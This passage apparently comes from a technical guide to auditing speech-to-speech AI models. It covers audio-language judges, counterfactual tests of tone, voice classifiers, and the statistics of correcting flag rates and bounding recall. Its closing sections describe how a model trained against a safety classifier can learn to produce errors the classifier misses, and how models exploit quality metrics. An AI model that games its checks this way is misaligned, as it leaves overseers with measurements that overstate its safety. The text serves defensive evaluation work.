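When the transcripts came from Whisper instead, LLaMA's sensitivity fell from 0.457 to 0.282 with Whisper large and 0.288 with the smaller Whisper base. Its specificity hardly changed. Even with Whisper's transcripts, LLaMA was about as sensitive as the best audio-language model was with exact transcripts.

The fall is large given how few errors Whisper made. Its word error rate on the unsafe turns was 1.95% for the large version and 5.27% for the base version. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that one mistake can remove most of the evidence, because an unsafe turn may contain only a few harmful words. That is plausible, but the base version made more than twice as many errors and caused no greater loss, so word error rate is a poor guide to how well a judge will work with a transcriber.

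The noisy transcripts affected other judges differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's specificity fell from 1.0 to 0.4 when it had only the large version's transcripts. It fell only to 0.8 when the model also had the audio, which partly made up for the transcription errors.

Ivry and Watanabe measured how prosody (the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech) affected the judges' scores. They repeated the test after cutting the audio into 160-millisecond pieces and reversing each one, which made the words unintelligible but kept the overall timing and loudness. The effect on MERaLiON's sensitivity was −0.055 with normal audio and −0.088 with the reversed pieces. Audio Flamingo 3's sensitivity barely changed in either test. So at least one judge responded to more than words, but this seems to have made it less sensitive to harm.

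### Testing whether a judge uses the sound

A judge can score well on ordinary test clips by using only the words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) prevents this with a counterfactual audit, which keeps the words the same and tests whether the verdict would change if the voice were different.

Each item has two recordings of a user saying the same words, such as one angry and one sad, and two spoken replies from an assistant. Each reply suits a different recording. The judge gets one recording and chooses between the two replies, then does the same for the other recording.

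If a judge uses only the words, it has no basis for choosing differently the second time. It will pick the same reply twice and be right once. The same is true of a judge that always prefers the longer or politer reply. If c is the share of pairs in which a judge changes its choice correctly, and w is the share in which it changes its choice the wrong way round, then:

accuracy = 1/2 + (c − w) / 2

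An accuracy of 50% means that the sound gave the judge no net help.

Miller and colleagues used 189 short utterances and 500 pairs of longer conversations. The user became frustrated at a different point in each conversation in a pair, and the right reply addressed the cause. They also ran an easier test, in which the judge received both recordings at once and matched them to the replies. Guessing gives 50% in every column of the table. All prompts told the judge to pay attention to tone or to changes in emotion.

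| Judge | Short, one recording | Short, both recordings | Long, one recording | Long, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |

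By the formula, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 65.3% means correct changes exceeded wrong ones by about 31 percentage points. GPT-4o's margin was about 8 points, which could be chance. In the longer conversations, no judge did much better than guessing from one recording.

The Gemini models did far better when given both recordings, so they could detect differences in the voices. Matching is easier because the judge only has to decide which recording sounds angrier. A real conversation provides only one recording, so a judge that succeeds at matching may not work there.

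People also found the short utterances hard to judge. Eight listeners scored between 54% and 100%, with a median of 63%, and the one who scored 100% was one of the researchers. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore about as accurate as a typical listener. The longer conversations are stronger evidence against the judges, because all five listeners scored between 87.5% and 93.9% on them.

#### Where the judges failed

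Miller and colleagues also tested the steps of the task separately. They asked each judge to identify the user's emotion and, in another test, to choose a reply after being told the emotion in words. On the short utterances, GPT-4o often failed to identify the emotion. Even when Gemini 3 Pro passed both of these simpler tests, it chose the wrong reply from the audio 26% of the time. Two judges with similar accuracy may therefore need different fixes.

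#### Limits of synthetic speech

Most of the audit's audio is synthetic. Miller and colleagues used text-to-speech software to change the emotion while keeping the words fixed, but real anger may be quieter or more mixed than a synthesizer's version. For important turns in the long conversations, they generated several versions and kept the one their software rated clearest.

Miller and colleagues repeated the short test with human recordings and found very similar patterns of success and failure, with correlations above 0.9 for every model. Synthetic speech is therefore unlikely to have caused the main result on that test. The check covered only short English utterances, and the human recordings were acted. The main test used synthetic speech instead of these recordings because the actors often failed to express the emotion clearly.

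The audit also tests how judges respond to a user's voice. An evaluator could adapt this test to generated speech by recording an assistant saying "Your order will arrive on Friday" in a calm tone and in a mocking one, then having the judge apply a policy that forbids mockery. If the judge passes both recordings or flags both, it is not using the tone to decide.

### Recognizing a voice and acting on it

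Wang and colleagues found that a model may recognize an important feature of the audio and still fail to use it in its reply. In the part of VoxSafeBench with children's voices, they asked models directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, then compared the answers with the models' replies to requests that an adult should handle, such as using a power drill. A reply counted as safe only if it took into account that the speaker was a child.

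| Model | Recognized the child's voice | Safe reply from audio | Safe reply when told about the child in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking version | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.3% | Not reported |

Qwen3-Omni almost always recognized the child but almost never changed its reply, even though the prompt had reminded it that the speaker's identity might matter. Kimi-Audio rarely recognized the child at all. Its recognition score of 1.3% suggests that nearly all the clips had a child's voice, because guessing on an even mix would give 50%. The recognition scores are therefore close to recall and don't show how often a model would mistake an adult for a child.

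Anger was harder for Gemini 3 Pro, which recognized it in 64.3% of clips and gave a safe reply in 16.3%. Stating in words that the speaker was angry raised the share of safe replies only to 32.0%, so the model often failed to calm the situation even with that information.

VoxSafeBench tests how models reply to users' audio, not whether they can find defects in generated audio, but the gap still suggests a way to use a judge. An evaluator can ask the judge "Is this a child's voice?" and "Are the words sexual?" and have ordinary software apply the policy to the answers, instead of asking only whether the clip breaks the policy. The judge then doesn't have to perform the step at which Qwen3-Omni failed, but the evaluator has to know in advance which questions to ask.

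### Dividing the work

A narrow classifier is the better choice when the policy specifies a property that people can label consistently, and voice identity is the clearest case. Park and colleagues tested whether ECAPA-TDNN and six judges could pick which of two clips had the same speaker as a reference clip. ECAPA-TDNN was right in all 100 cases. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 88% of the time when the clips were joined into one recording, but only 50% when it received them separately. The wrong speakers were not chosen to closely imitate the right one, so ECAPA-TDNN would probably make some mistakes on close imitations.

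| Artifact | Main check | Where the other method helps |
|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution voice | Speaker embeddings | A judge can assess whether the user asked for a character voice |
| Gunshots, screams and other listed sounds | Sound-event classifier | A judge can assess whether the sound fits the story |
| Hiss and distortion | Speech-quality predictor | A judge adds little, given the poor results on inserted glitches |
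| Child's voice with sexual words | Voice classifier, text grader and paired rule | A judge can review borderline scores |
| Mocking tone or badly timed laughter | Judge, with human review | A laughter detector can find clips to review |
| Sounds that nobody listed | Anomaly detector | A judge can suggest a description |

The judge's role in this table partly depends on abilities that current judges have not reliably shown. Deciding whether a laugh or a tone is suitable requires context, and Miller and colleagues' results show that current judges often fail at this kind of decision. Until a judge passes a counterfactual test on the relevant property, people should make the final decision. The general models' weak scores on AudioSafetyBench are another reason not to use a judge alone for named voices.

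Classifiers and judges can check each other only if they work independently. Park and colleagues gave judges recordings with deliberately wrong emotion labels, which they attributed to a classifier. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 47% with the audio alone to 10%, and GPT-Audio's fell from 29% to 0%. When the wrong label was for the recording's language, both models were still right at least 99% of the time. The judges mostly copied labels for properties they could not determine from the sound, and those are the properties on which an evaluator most needs a second opinion.

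An evaluator should run the judge without showing it the classifier's result, and have a person listen to any clip on which the two disagree. To check a suspected gunshot, the evaluator can ask the judge what happens at that moment in the clip, then ask the same question about moments where the classifier found nothing. If the judge reports gunshots at those moments too, its agreement with the classifier is not evidence of a gunshot.

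To test the judge, the evaluator can take replies in which neither the classifier nor a listener detected an unwanted sound, insert a gunshot or a few seconds of another voice, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Listeners should also hear some of the clips that passed both the classifier and the judge, because both can miss the same sound.

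## What the error rates allow an audit to conclude

An audit of a speech model should end with a claim about the model, such as "it uses the wrong voice in fewer than one reply in 1,000". A classifier only produces flags, and it raises some false ones and misses some real cases. To turn a count of flags into such a claim, the auditor has to know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake and how rare the problem is.

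### Precision when deviations are rare

In English, GPT-4o's voice classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. OpenAI did not publish what share of the test clips were deviations, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

Suppose half of 1,000 test clips were deviations. The classifier flagged all 500 of them. If 96% of its flags were correct, it flagged about 521 clips in total. It therefore wrongly flagged about 21 of the 500 normal clips, or 4.2%.

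Suppose the same classifier checks 100,000 clips from ordinary use, with one deviation per 1,000. It flags all 100 deviations and about 4,160 normal clips, so its precision is 100 / 4,260, or about 2.3%. Precision is lower than before, at the same error rates, because there are many more normal clips per deviation.

The result depends heavily on the assumed mix. If π is the share of deviations in the test, then:

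false-positive rate = recall × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

| Share of test clips that were deviations | Implied false-positive rate | Precision at one deviation per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 70% |

The top row is implausible because users would have noticed if the live check had cut off more than a third of normal conversations. The other rows are harder to rule out.

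Even a much better classifier can produce many false flags when violations are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that if 0.1% of content is in violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune their labeling model to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

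Low precision is less of a problem if people check the flagged clips. At ten seconds per clip, listening to all 4,260 of them takes about 12 hours, compared with 278 hours for the full 100,000. But an auditor who reported the raw flag rate as the model's failure rate would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 43.

### What a perfect score shows

A classifier that catches every deviation in a test may still miss some in use. If its true recall is r, the chance that it catches all n deviations in a test is rⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% lower bound on recall:

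r = 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3/n

| Deviations in the test, all caught | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 15 | 82% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the exact numbers of trials without a failure needed to support failure rates below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. These bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred clips cut from ten conversations aren't independent, because a classifier that recognizes one copied voice will probably recognize it again a few seconds later.

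Rounding can also hide misses. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the number of trials or the rounding rule. Likewise, a reported 100% could be rounded from 995 out of 1,000.

#### When an audit finds nothing

The same bound applies to the speech model's rate of wrong voices. If a perfect classifier finds none in 3,000 independent replies, the rate is probably below 0.1%. A classifier with only 50% recall would miss about half of any wrong voices, so the bound doubles to 0.2%.

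A clean result is also weak evidence that a rare fault has become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate half as high. A clean run of 520 prompts is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them. A test of this size is useful for more common faults. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate.

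Tests that provoke the fault can be far more efficient than ordinary prompts. Suppose a recording with a faint cough makes a faulty model copy the user's voice 90% of the time and a repaired model 10% of the time. One clean trial is nine times as likely with the repaired model. By Kaur's calculation, an auditor would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a rate had fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two models' rates. A recording that made both models copy the voice 90% of the time would provoke many failures but would not show which model was better.

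### Correcting the flag rate

When the classifier does flag some replies, the auditor can correct the flag rate for its mistakes. The correction uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of normal clips that the classifier passes. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. If θ is the true share of deviations, the classifier's flags come from two sources:

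flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.985 flags 2% of replies:

θ = (0.02 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.885 ≈ 0.56%

Out of 10,000 replies, the classifier flagged 200. About 149 of those flags were false and 51 were correct, and the classifier missed about 6 other deviations. The true deviation rate is therefore a little over a quarter of the flag rate.

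#### A small error in specificity

The estimate changes greatly if the specificity is slightly wrong:

| Specificity | Estimated share of deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.980 | 0% |
| 0.982 | 0.23% |
| 0.985 | 0.56% |
| 0.988 | 0.90% |
| 0.990 | 1.12% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 0.56% to 0.64%.

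Epidemiologists faced this problem in an antibody survey in Santa Clara, California, where 1.5% of people tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) reanalyzed the survey with several statistical methods. When the specificity estimate came from only 371 samples, all but one of the 95% confidence intervals for prevalence included zero, so all the positive results could have been false positives.

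A confidence interval for θ must therefore include the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that does this. The auditor measures the error rates on calibration clips, which people have labeled. The table applies the formula to the example above, with sensitivity measured on 100 deviations:

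| Replies tested | Normal calibration clips | 95% interval for the share of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0% to 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% to 1.0% |

The interval narrows a lot with ten times as many labeled normal clips, but barely with ten times as many tested replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed labeling budget, which in this example works out to about 19 normal clips for each deviation. A balanced calibration set would therefore waste much of the budget.

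#### When the correction fails

If the flag rate is lower than the classifier's measured false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, replaces negative results with zero. In an audit, that zero would mean only that false alarms could explain all the flags.

If a classifier flags nothing, the formula's estimate is zero or less, whatever the specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of text-based AI agents that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The only way to find those defects was to have people check what the judge had passed.

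The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on the calibration clips as on the replies being tested. The share of deviations can differ between the two sets, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, so an auditor may add deviations to the calibration set. But those deviations must be as hard to detect as the model's own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch can bias the result without showing up in the paper's own diagnostic checks.

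The normal clips used to measure specificity can be unrepresentative too. A classifier might have a specificity of 0.90 on AudioSafetyBench's deliberately difficult harmless clips and 0.995 on ordinary replies. If it flagged 2% of the replies in an audit, the lower figure would give a negative estimate of the share with unwanted audio, while the higher one would give about 1.7%.

### Choosing the conversations

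An auditor needs a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Stress tests with inputs such as faint coughs, car noise or repeated requests for a scream reveal failures that a random sample may be too small to contain. The auditor should report the two sets of results separately, because the failure rate in a stress test depends on how hard the tester tried.

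OpenAI tested GPT-Live on both real and synthetic prompts, which it calls complementary. The synthetic prompts covered rare situations, while the real ones more often had long histories, ambiguous requests and persistent users. Failures on the real prompts could be subtler and less severe. Neither set was a random sample of ordinary use.

A purely random sample may contain very few deviations, so Dobi and colleagues sample risky items more often and then give them less weight in the estimate. If a clip was ten times as likely as another to enter the sample, it counts for a tenth as much. At Pinterest, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample without biasing the estimate.

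An auditor of a speech model could use the classifier's score in the same way, by oversampling replies with low voice similarity, but the weights should not be extreme. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to a risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few clips that were unlikely to be sampled then had very large weights.

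The auditor should run both the transcript grader and the audio classifiers on every sampled reply. This shows how many problems each finds that the other misses, and so how much the audio checks add.

### Listening to flagged and unflagged clips

Suppose a voice classifier flags 200 of 10,000 replies, and listeners confirm that 50 of them are in the wrong voice. The classifier's precision is 25%. If it missed 5 other wrong-voice replies, its recall is 91%, and if it missed 500, its recall is 9%. Listening to the flagged replies can't distinguish these two cases, because all the missed ones are among the 9,800 it didn't flag.

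Listeners therefore also need to hear a random sample of the unflagged clips. If they hear 500 and find two wrong voices, the estimated number of misses is 2/500 × 9,800, or about 39. The classifier's recall would be 50/89, or 56%, and the model's failure rate would be about 0.9%.

Even if the listeners find no misses in the 500 clips, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged clips could be in the wrong voice. That would be 59 misses, which would lower recall to 46%. To show that recall was at least 90%, the listeners would have to check several thousand unflagged clips without finding a miss.

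Auditors can use listeners' time better by sampling more heavily near the threshold. Suppose 800 unflagged clips have borderline scores and 9,000 do not. Listeners hear 400 of the borderline clips, so each stands for two, and 300 of the others, so each stands for 30. If they find six misses in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 6 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 42 misses. A single clip accounts for 30 of the 42, so the auditor should report a wide interval and, if possible, have listeners hear more clips from the second group.

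Listeners make mistakes too. If they wrongly hear a fault in 1% of normal clips, they will report about five misses in 500 unflagged clips even if there are none, and the auditor will scale that up to an estimate of 98 misses in total. A second and third listener should check every reported miss. Dobi and colleagues validate their labeling model against the majority judgment of three people before they publish its estimates. Mixing flagged and unflagged clips and hiding the classifier's verdicts also helps keep listeners from expecting a fault in one group and normal speech in the other.

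### Results by language, voice and length

A classifier can have high overall recall and still miss many of the deviations in some languages. If 90% of deviations are in English, and the classifier catches 98% of those but only 60% of the ones in other languages, its overall recall will be about 94%.

Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, tested speaker verification on 159 men with English accents from nine countries. One system, using the same threshold for everyone, mistook two different men with Indian accents for the same person in 8.63% of comparisons, about ten times the rate for US accents. In a voice audit, the same error would mean missing a deviation from the expected voice.

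The system could still separate same-speaker from different-speaker pairs fairly well within each accent. The main problem was the shared threshold, which was too low for Indian accents because pairs of different speakers with those accents had higher similarity scores. With a different scoring method and training data balanced by nationality, the error rates fell to 0.51% for Indian accents and 0.26% for US accents. But when Estevez and Ferrer left Indian speakers out of that training data, performance on Indian accents was as poor as without balancing.

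The study is from 2022 and had only 17 to 19 speakers per accent, so the exact ratio may not hold for current systems. It also compared people who shared an accent. If the approved voice has a US accent, a copy of a user with an Indian accent may be easy to detect. A checker is more likely to miss a deviation when the approved voice and the copied one share an accent that was rare in the checker's training data.

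Auditors should therefore measure the error rates separately for each language and each approved voice, which takes many more clips. If 300 deviations are spread evenly over 20 languages, each language has only 15. Catching all 300 supports a claim of at least 99% recall overall, but only at least 82% for each language.

Clip length also affects the error rates, so short and long replies need separate results. A failure rate per reply makes a model that gives long replies look worse than one that gives short replies, even if both fail equally often per minute of speech. Reporting the rate per minute as well avoids this.

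### When the test clips differ from the model's errors

A classifier can do well on a collection of sound effects and cloned voices but miss the faults of a new speech model. The best evidence comes from research on detecting synthetic audio, such as *SynSFX* (2026), which tested detectors of synthetic sound effects. Two detectors had equal error rates of about 2% and 5% on sounds from generators used in training. With unfamiliar generators, the reported rates were 30% to 37%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

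*AUDETER* (2025) similarly found that detectors of synthetic speech were notably less accurate on speech from newer text-to-speech systems. *TwinShift* (2025) explains why ordinary tests can miss this weakness. Researchers often pool clips from many generators and split them at random into training and test sets, so a detector can succeed by recognizing quirks of generators it has already trained on.

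A gunshot sounds much the same whatever its source, so a gunshot detector may lose less accuracy on an unfamiliar generator than a detector that tells synthetic from real audio. But voice copying and glitches may vary more between models, and a classifier trained on one model's glitches could easily learn quirks that the next model lacks. A fairer test leaves out all clips from at least one generator during training and uses only those clips for testing.

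The best calibration clips are the model's own mistakes, but collecting them can take a lot of work. If a model uses the wrong voice once in 1,000 replies, people would have to listen to about 300,000 replies to find 300 cases. Using the classifier to find them would require much less listening, but it would leave out the cases that the classifier misses. Stress tests and early versions of the model can supply more examples. Auditors can also insert other voices into normal replies, although a classifier may detect these more easily than the model's own mistakes.

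### Using one classifier for training, blocking and measurement

A classifier's score becomes less reliable once a developer trains the model to improve it. Suppose a model uses the wrong voice in 100 of 100,000 replies. In 80 cases the voice is obviously different, and the classifier catches them all. The other 20 are close copies of the approved voice, and it misses them all. The developer then trains the model to avoid flags:

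| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong voices | 80 | 4 |
| Close copies | 20 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 4 |
| Recall | 80% | 17% |

Correct flags fall by 95%, but wrong voices fall by only 76%. Correcting for the old recall of 80% gives an estimate of 5 wrong voices when there are 24. If the developer also blocks every flagged reply and runs the same classifier on the replies users heard, the classifier will flag none of them, even though they include all 20 close copies.

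Filtering training data has a similar effect. The classifier removes the obvious examples and leaves the close copies, so a model trained on the remaining data may learn to produce the errors the classifier can't detect.

Speech developers already train on the kinds of scores that an auditor might use. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) rewards a text-to-speech model for speaker similarity, accurate transcription by ASR software and a high score from DNSMOS, the speech-quality predictor. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained on one such score and then evaluated on it. A better score shows that the training worked as intended, but listeners may not notice an improvement.

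The problem predates speech-to-speech models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that language models could reach very low scores on an automatic toxicity measure, and that it was unclear whether people would see further reductions as improvements. *The PESQetarian* (2024) showed that a model for cleaning up noisy speech could exploit the quality measure it was trained to improve. Asonitis and colleagues found that rewarding an equal mix of several quality scores made such exploitation harder than rewarding a single score. A mix is a better training target, but the scores in it still can't serve as independent evidence once a model has been trained on them.

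OpenAI's published precision and recall for GPT-4o's live voice check can still be valid if OpenAI knew from other evidence which test clips were deviations.

Dobi and colleagues keep measurement separate from enforcement. The models that enforce Pinterest's rules help choose which items to sample, but a different model labels those items, and people check a random subset of the labels.

A second classifier is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one classifier misses 10% of deviations and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of deviations get past both. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* recommends using bounds, which here allow any figure from 0% to 10%. Two classifiers built on ECAPA-TDNN could easily be near the upper end, because if one classifies a close copy as normal, the other may too.

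Having people listen to a random sample of clips is the safest check, as long as the developer keeps those clips out of later training. If the developer trains on them, the next audit will need new clips.
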